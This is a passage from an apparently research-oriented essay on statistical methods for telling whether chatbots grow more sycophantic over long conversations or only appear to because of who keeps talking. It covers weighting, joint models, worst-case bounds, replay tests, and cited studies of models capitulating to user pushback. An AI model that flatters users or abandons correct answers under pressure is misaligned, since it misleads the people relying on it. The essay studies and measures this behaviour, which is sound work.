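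Subtracting attributes 13.4 points to selection and only 2 to drift. Yet if the drift disappeared, the log rate would fall by 9.4 points, from 19.0% to 9.6%. The two figures for drift differ because the experiment averages it over everyone who started, most of whom had calm conversations, while in the log it appears mainly in the contested conversations that lasted. No single subtraction can divide the increase between selection and drift, even though the users, model and measurements match perfectly.

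In practice, fixed-length tests and logs of real conversations differ in more than who sets the length. Claude Sonnet 5's 74% is the share of conversations that had collapsed by turn 25, which is different from a per-turn rate in a log. Its risk per turn at that point was only about 1%. The simulated user objects in every message after the first, whereas most conversations in Anthropic's study of personal guidance contained no pushback. Results also depend on the questions. In the medical trials, the sycophancy rate was 16.6% for questions about risk factors and how common diseases are, but between 1.8% and 5.5% for the other categories.

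The way researchers connect to a model can change the result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 simulated conversations of exactly 20 turns, in which the user drifted into conspiracy theories, delusions or pseudoscience. They tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 on the ChatGPT website and through the API, the connection that software uses. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API as on the website. ChatGPT-5's was more intense on the website, but by a smaller margin. Tests of the same API model two months apart also gave opposite results.

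Results from an API experiment could therefore differ from those in a log of website conversations even without selection. Replaying the logged conversations through the same model would remove some of these mismatches, because the questions and objections would come from the users in the log.

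## How can drift be separated from selection in the logs?

The simplest methods need only counts from an ordinary chat log, which are enough for a first test of drift. More demanding methods need a model of why people leave, or access to the chatbot so that researchers can run it again. Each method works only under certain assumptions about how conversations end.

### Counting only replies to pushback

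The per-turn rate covers every reply at a given turn, including replies to messages with no pushback. A better measure is the share of replies to pushback in which the model gives in. Suppose pushback makes up 10% of user messages at turn two and 40% at turn ten, and the model gives in 15% of the time it meets pushback at both turns. The per-turn rate rises from 1.5% to 6% because users push back more often, although the model has not become easier to persuade.

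Comparing objections at turn ten with those at turn two assumes that they are similar. But a first objection may be a mild "are you sure?", while a fourth comes from someone who has already rejected three answers. Researchers can partly deal with this by counting only the first objection in each conversation. A first objection at turn ten follows a long stretch without dispute, so approval-seeking drift should show up there if friendly agreement makes the chatbot less likely to disagree next.

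People who first object at turn ten may still differ from those who object at turn two. The measure also controls for pushback, and doing so can hide real drift or create a false link.

### Were long conversations different from the start?

If length makes long conversations more sycophantic, their first few turns should look much like those of shorter ones. Researchers can check this by comparing turns one to three of conversations that ended soon afterwards with the same turns of conversations that ran long. Length can't have caused any difference in these turns, because all the conversations were equally long at that point.

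In the earlier example of 800 calm and 200 contested conversations, the capitulation rate over the first three turns is 4.9% in conversations that end between turns four and six, and 9.6% in those that reach turn ten. The rate at turn ten is also 9.6%, so length does not explain the higher rate in the longer conversations.

The comparison should include only shorter conversations that continue for at least one turn after the third. Otherwise it includes final replies, which may be the reason the user left. Even this precaution fails if every user leaves as soon as the model capitulates, because then neither group can contain a capitulation in its first three turns, whatever the users are like. A capitulation rate of 0% in both groups is therefore not evidence that the groups started out alike.

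An early difference can also have several causes. The users with long conversations may have been more determined, or the model may have flattered them from the start and kept them writing. The first reply is the easiest to interpret, because the model has not yet influenced anything the user wrote. It can show flattery but not capitulation, since the model has not yet taken a position it could abandon. Conlon and Schwardmann scored first replies separately in their experiment on decisions, because what a chatbot raises later depends on what the participant says to it.

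Finding no early difference between long and short conversations doesn't rule out selection. Two users may both spend five turns planning a holiday before one of them brings up a quarrel with their sister. The quarrel could account for both the extra length of that conversation and the chatbot's later capitulation.

### Comparing a conversation or a person with itself

A within-conversation comparison measures later replies against earlier ones in the same conversation. The user, the opening request and usually the model are the same for both, so none of them can explain a difference. In the calm and contested example, this comparison correctly shows no drift, because neither kind of conversation becomes riskier over time.

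A within-user analysis compares one person's long conversations with their short ones, much as Bisbee and colleagues compared different WildChat conversations by the same user. This controls for stable traits such as stubbornness, but not for differences between tasks, since someone may ask for a recipe in one chat and argue about a divorce in the next.

Neither comparison removes the bias from informative dropout, and comparing turns within a conversation can make that bias worse. If users leave as soon as the model yields, the risk of yielding seems to jump at the last turn, as in the earlier example of five-turn conversations.

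These comparisons also use only part of the data. A conversation with one turn has no later reply to compare, which excludes 59% of the first WildChat release. A common regression for yes-or-no outcomes ignores conversations in which the model always or never gave in. Within-user comparisons lose even more data, because about 95% of users in the larger WildChat release had only one conversation. The results therefore describe returning users, who may differ from the rest.

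### Weighting the conversations that continued

Inverse-probability weighting gives extra weight to conversations that continued so that they also represent similar ones that ended. Horvitz and Thompson proposed the method for surveys, according to *Attention‐deficit hyperactivity disorder symptoms and brain morphology*, and medical researchers now use it when participants drop out of a study. If only half of the participants of a certain kind remain, each one counts twice.

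Suppose 50 of 100 conversations include early pushback. Of these, 80% continue, compared with 40% of the other 50. At the next turn, the model capitulates in 20% of the continuing conversations that had early pushback and 5% of those that did not.

| | Early pushback | No early pushback | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations at the start | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Conversations that continue | 40 | 20 | 60 |
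| Capitulations at the next turn | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Weight for each conversation | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 | – |
| Weighted conversations | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weighted capitulations | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |

The observed rate is 9 of 60, or 15%. The weighted rate is 12.5%, which is what the rate would have been if all 100 conversations had continued, assuming the ones that ended would have gone like similar ones that continued. Selection therefore raised the observed rate by 2.5 percentage points.

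*Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* warns that calculating the weights requires information about the people who left, which medical researchers often lack. Chat logs suit the method better in this respect, because a complete log contains everything a user wrote before leaving. But weighting cannot repair a collection that never included the short conversations, such as a set of chats that users chose to publish.

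The main assumption is that the log records everything that affects both whether users leave and whether the model would capitulate if they stayed. Private dissatisfaction is an obvious threat to this assumption, since participants in the ThoughtTrace study left more than half of the faults they found unmentioned to the chatbot. Suppose that half of the 50 users who did not push back were quietly unhappy, and that only 20% of the unhappy users continued, compared with 60% of the contented ones. If all 50 had continued, the unhappy users would have started to object, and the model would have capitulated to 17% of them and 1% of the contented users.

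This would produce the same expected figures in the log. About 20 of these 50 conversations continue, and 5% of those contain a capitulation at the next turn. But if all 50 had continued, the rate would have been 9% instead of 5%, and the true overall rate is therefore 14.5%. The weighted estimate of 12.5% is further from that than the raw 15%.

Even if weighting barely changes a result, dropout may still have biased it. *Missing data approaches in longitudinal studies of aging*, which followed frailty in older Americans, found similar results from weighting and from excluding people who had dropped out. Dropout may have been unrelated to frailty, but the researchers point out that their weights may also have been wrong or have left out unmeasured reasons for leaving. A chat study that weights by topic and message length could likewise miss dissatisfaction that users don't express.

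Weighting also requires every kind of conversation to have some chance of continuing. If free accounts stop at turn eight, no free conversation reaches turn ten, so there are none to weight up. When the chance is small but above zero, a few conversations can dominate the result. *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* lists this among the method's weaknesses. A conversation that reaches turn ten has continued nine times, so its weight is the product of nine weights. With an 80% chance of continuing each time, the weight is about 7.5. With a 40% chance, it is about 3,800, and one mislabeled reply could change the estimate substantially.

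### Does a finished conversation have a tenth turn?

The weighted rate estimates what the rate would be if nobody had left. That hypothetical may make sense for users who gave up, but it is odd for someone who asked how to boil an egg and got the answer.

Researchers who study old age face a similar problem when participants die. *Methods for handling longitudinal outcome processes truncated by dropout and death* uses lung measurements from Swedish twins aged 80 or over. Of the planned measurements, 27% are missing because participants dropped out and 24% because they died. The researchers could have measured the lung function of people who dropped out, but the dead had none to measure, so the goal was to estimate average lung function among those still alive at each visit. *Accommodating informative dropout and death* notes that some common models instead fill in values beyond death, and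 so describe what statisticians call an "immortal cohort".

The equivalent for a chat log would be to use weights to correct for abandonment but not for finished tasks. This would estimate the capitulation rate at turn ten among conversations in which the user still needed something. Researchers would have to tell the two kinds of ending apart, which is hard to do from logs.

Clinical trials have formal guidance on how to define the result when an event such as death cuts off the measurements. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, discuss its four strategies, which could apply to a chatbot as follows:

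- *Hypothetical*: estimate how often the model would capitulate at turn ten if every conversation got that far.
- *Composite*: treat the ending as part of the outcome, for instance by counting a conversation as a failure if the model capitulates or the user abandons it.
- *While alive*: measure the capitulation rate only up to the point where each conversation ends.
- *Principal stratum*: when comparing two versions of a model, consider only users who would have reached turn ten with either version.

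The while-alive rate is the easiest to calculate and describes what users saw. The principal-stratum rate compares the same kind of user across both versions, but nobody can observe which users belong to the stratum, because each person talks to only one version at a time.

### Modelling capitulation and leaving together

If people leave for reasons the log doesn't record, researchers can try to infer the hidden influence from the pattern of behaviour and departures. A *joint model* does this with two linked equations. For a chat log, a simple version would be

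log-odds of capitulation at turn *t* = β₀ + β₁ · *t* + *b*

log rate of leaving after turn *t* = γ(*t*) + α · *b*

Here *b* is a hidden tendency that differs between conversations, such as how persuasive the user is, and γ(*t*) is the usual pattern of leaving at each turn. Conversations prone to capitulation last longer if α is negative and end sooner if it is positive. The number of interest is β₁, which is how much the risk of capitulation changes with each turn after allowing for the link between this hidden tendency and leaving.

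In a close parallel from health apps, *Analyzing mHealth Engagement* jointly models how much people use an app each week and how soon they drop out of the study. Moore and colleagues modelled something like dropout alone when they predicted the number of messages remaining in a conversation from what the current message contained. A joint analysis of their logs would also model how the chatbot's behaviour changed over the conversation.

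*Regression methods for investigating risk factors of chronic kidney disease outcomes* explains that standard methods are enough when patients drop out for reasons that are unrelated to their kidney function or that depend only on earlier measurements. Joint models become necessary when dropout depends on unobserved values. In a chat log, a lost connection would be unrelated to the model's behaviour, and if a user leaves because of a visible refusal, the log records that refusal. The difficult case is a user who leaves because they privately expect the next answer to be useless, since the log doesn't record that expectation.

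Joint models can represent dropout more realistically. *Analysis of Cohort Stepped Wedge Cluster‐Randomized Trials With Nonignorable Dropout* lets dropout depend separately on hidden traits of a group and of each person within it. In chat logs, the group would be a user and its members would be that user's conversations. According to *Modelling variable dropout in randomised controlled trials with longitudinal outcomes*, the standard joint model treats all departures alike. *Joint modeling of multivariate longitudinal data and the dropout process* separates them in a study of intensive care, where measurements of a patient stop when the patient either recovers enough to leave or dies. A model of chat logs should likewise separate users who leave satisfied from those who give up.

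The weakness of a joint model is that its results depend heavily on its assumptions. The version above keeps *b* the same throughout a conversation, but someone's patience can run out after one bad reply. The model also has to assume a shape for the distribution of *b*, usually a bell curve. The data can't fully test these assumptions, because they don't include the replies that would have followed if the conversations had continued. A study that uses a joint model should therefore report whether its estimate of β₁ stays similar under other reasonable assumptions.

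### How wrong could the answer be?

Worst-case bounds require no assumptions about why people left. If a share *s* of conversations reach a given turn and the model capitulates in a share *c* of those, then the capitulation rate across all conversations, had they all reached that turn, must lie between *s* · *c* and *s* · *c* + (1 − *s*). The lower bound is the rate if the model would never have capitulated in the missing conversations, and the upper bound is the rate if it always would have.

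Suppose 5% of conversations reach turn ten and the model capitulates in 20% of those. If every conversation had reached turn ten, the rate could have been anywhere from 1% to 96%. Any single estimate of that rate therefore depends almost entirely on assumptions about the 95% of conversations that ended earlier.

The bounds are much tighter over one step. If 85% of the conversations that reach turn nine continue to turn ten, and the capitulation rate at turn ten is again 20%, then the rate would have been between 17% and 32% had they all continued. These bounds don't account for people who left earlier, but they may be enough to show whether the latest departures could explain a sudden jump.

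Mild assumptions also narrow the range. If researchers assume that the model would have capitulated between half and twice as often in the conversations that ended early as in those that reached turn ten, the range shrinks from 1–96% to 10.5–39%. If the rate at turn one was 5% across all conversations, that would be evidence of a real rise within conversations.

It is often more useful to calculate how different the missing conversations would have to be to overturn the result, so that readers can judge whether such a difference is plausible. In this example, the rise disappears if the model would have capitulated in about 4.2% of the missing conversations, roughly a fifth of the observed 20%. The calm and contested conversations in the earlier example differed by the same ratio, so a difference this large isn't far-fetched.

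### Replaying logged conversations

Researchers who can rerun the model can use a stronger test. They take the first part of a logged conversation, called a *prefix*, add a test question, and see how the model answers. They also ask the same question after a shortened version of the prefix, or after unrelated text of the same length. Because the researchers choose which history the model receives, the user's decision to continue can't explain a difference between the replies.

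To test capitulation, researchers could take a ten-turn conversation, add a question about cooked rice left out overnight, and follow the model's answer with a fixed objection. They could also cut the same conversation at turns two, five and ten and ask the question at each point. This would compare the model's answers at different points in the same conversation without informative dropout, since the test doesn't depend on the user staying.

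The test question has to make sense without the history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from WildChat and another collection with different parts of the history removed. Only 36.4% of later user messages made sense without any history, so deleting it will often make a reply worse just because the user's message is now unclear. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary did little harm to quality and sometimes improved it. A summary may therefore be a better short history than none, though Huang and colleagues measured reply quality, not capitulation.

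It also matters whether an effect comes from the amount of text or its content. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with tasks whose instructions reached the model piece by piece. They replayed the recorded user messages but replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". In a subset of 264 conversations, this raised scores by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply raised them by 0.068, so almost all of the gain came from removing what the model had said rather than from shortening the text. Across all 2,973 conversations in the main test, the gain was 0.027.

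Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time. This method could help test whether giving in once makes a model more likely to give in again, a question that ordinary statistics handle badly. Researchers could replace the first capitulation with a neutral reply and keep the user's later messages the same. But the user wrote those messages in response to the original reply. Someone who has just got their way might write "thanks, so what about chicken?", which fits poorly after a firm answer. Li and colleagues say that their estimates exclude any effect of users adapting to the changed replies, including by stopping or arguing more.

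The most direct evidence on sycophancy is from Meta. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages that invited unwarranted agreement. They placed the same messages after different prewritten histories and compared the results with those without a history.

| History before the test message | Change in inappropriate agreement, percentage points |
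|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation about maths, science and coding, 32,000 tokens | −1.45 |
| Conversation with an invented user, 32,000 tokens | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| One-paragraph profile of the matching user | +6.97 |
| The profile, then the unrelated conversation | +2.42 |

On average, a long history made these models more sycophantic only if it contained personal material, and a paragraph of such material had a larger effect than 32,000 tokens of conversation. Jain and colleagues found that unrelated text increased sycophancy in some models, so length may matter for certain models or kinds of text. But the Meta result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that longer conversations make models more agreeable. Its main limitations are that the users were synthetic and each test message received only one reply, so the study didn't test whether models keep their position when a user objects.

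### Which conversations should researchers replay?

A replay study can still be biased by which prefixes it replays. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) sampled user messages uniformly from OpenAI's records, which gives long conversations more weight, and had a new model write the next reply. In a second test with WildChat, they regenerated the last reply in each of 100,000 random conversations. This gives every conversation equal weight but tests the model only at the point where each user left.

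Another difficulty is that users wrote the logged messages to a different model. Williams and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They estimate that, if the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. An error of that size would still allow a rare problem to be distinguished from a common one, but it is too large to detect a rise from 3.6% to 9.6%, like the one that selection produced in the calm and contested example. Replaying a model's own conversations is safer for studying length.

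For a deliberately difficult stress test in its study of personal guidance, Anthropic gave newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, parts of real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. The new model reads the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder to change course because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6.

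This is useful evidence about whether a model can recover from a bad start. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of length, because every prefix already contains sycophancy and Anthropic did not compare the same question with and without the history. A high rate of sycophancy could come from the number of turns, the earlier flattery or the user's situation.

Choosing prefixes by past failure also affects comparisons between models. If two models are equally sycophantic overall but fail in different conversations, picking only the conversations in which the older model failed will make the newer one look better. Some of the older model's failures will also have been due to chance, and would not recur if it answered the same message again. If Opus 4.6 was among the models whose failures Anthropic selected, part of its disadvantage could have come from this selection.

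The conversations came from people who had pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Those people were probably more pleased or annoyed than most. The set also probably contains too many long conversations, for two reasons unrelated to drift. The buttons appear under every reply, so a longer conversation has more chances to enter the pool. It also has more chances to contain the sycophantic reply that gets it selected.

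In an earlier post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic explains that a similar test with conversations about self-harm shows whether a new model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how likely it is to respond well from the start. For sycophancy, Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations without filtering for bad replies. Opus 4.5 corrected its course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic thinks Haiku did better because its training emphasised pushback, sometimes to a degree that users might find excessive. These conversations also came through the feedback button, so they are not a random sample.

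The OpenAI study offers some evidence that this choice matters. Williams and colleagues compared their uniform sample with a standard set of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half after a new model's release, the uniform sample correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. The standard set did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. Difficult prompts are useful for finding out whether a model can fail, but they are a poor guide to how often it will.

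### Limits, outages and model changes

Sometimes an outside event changes a conversation for reasons unrelated to the user or the latest reply. Such a *natural experiment* can stand in for random assignment. For example, a ten-minute server failure interrupts calm and contested conversations alike. Some users will return to the same thread and others will start a new one, and comparing them could show how the model treats similar people with and without the earlier history.

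Comparing interrupted with uninterrupted conversations can be misleading, because only users who return after an interruption provide data, and they may be the most determined. Interruptions may also be less random than they look. In the two-week study by Jain and colleagues, 97 queries failed because the service was unavailable or took longer than a minute to reply. The timeouts often affected complicated coding or technical tasks, which need longer answers, so the comparison would partly be between programmers and everyone else. Failures that affect the whole service at once are more suitable.

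Message limits have a similar weakness, because they stop only people who write a lot, and users who know about a limit may put more into each message. A change in the limit is more informative. If a company raised its maximum from ten turns to twenty, researchers could compare all conversations that reached turn ten shortly before and after the change. Those conversations would be alike up to that point if users had not yet adjusted to the new limit. The comparison would show how much more capitulation users see when they are free to continue. It would still mix drift with the effect of having more turns, and it would exclude people who leave at turn two.

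When a company replaces a model in the middle of a conversation, the user and the history stay the same. A sudden change in capitulation at that moment would suggest that the model affects capitulation, but it wouldn't show whether length does. Even the inference about the model is risky, because companies change other things too. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more while one model was in service than when a new one replaced it. They caution that changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its model, confound the comparison.

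Companies can avoid much of this by assigning models to users at random, as they already do in A/B tests. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's account of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in 2025 for being too sycophantic. Before the launch, OpenAI had A/B tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The same tests could have measured whether those users had longer conversations and how often the model gave in to them. The analysis would have to include everyone assigned to each version, because comparing only the users who reached turn ten would reintroduce selection.

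A company could also randomise the history. Whenever a conversation reached turn ten, the software would randomly either keep the full history or replace the earlier replies with summaries, and researchers would score the next reply. Nobody could leave between the random choice and the measurement. The result would apply only to people who reach turn ten, but a warning about long conversations is meant to help those people.

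### A checklist for studies of chat logs

A study that reports a link between length and capitulation should state:

- whether it claims that long conversations contain more capitulation, that later turns do, or that lengthening a conversation would cause more;
- what counts as a turn, and how the study handles edited messages, regenerated replies and conversations continued in a new chat;
- how conversations entered the dataset, and whether users could see the outcome before sharing them;
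- how many conversations and how many different users remain at each turn;
- the capitulation rate at each turn, both among all replies and among replies to pushback, with people having checked a sample of the labels;
- how the first three turns of long conversations compare with those of conversations that ended soon afterwards;
- who or what ended each conversation, where the log records it, including time limits, errors and the model itself, since Anthropic has let some Claude models end harmful conversations;
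- whether the estimate refers to conversations still going or to a world in which everyone continued, and, if the latter, the largest weights and the worst-case bounds.
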